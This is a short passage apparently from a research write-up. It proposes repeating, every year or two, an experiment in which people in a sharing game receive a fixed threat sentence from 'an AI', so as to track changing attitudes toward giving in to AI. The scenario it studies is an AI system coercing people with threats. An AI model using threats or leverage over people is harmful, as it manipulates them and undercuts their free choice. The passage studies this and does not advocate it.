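Repeating the same threat experiment every year or two would give a better answer. This would be possible even after the original model is gone, because the threat is a fixed sentence and first movers would still see the same words from something called "an AI". If they began to share more often, it would probably be because people's beliefs about AI had changed, or their feelings about giving in to it. Their estimates of the chance of punishment would help show which had changed.
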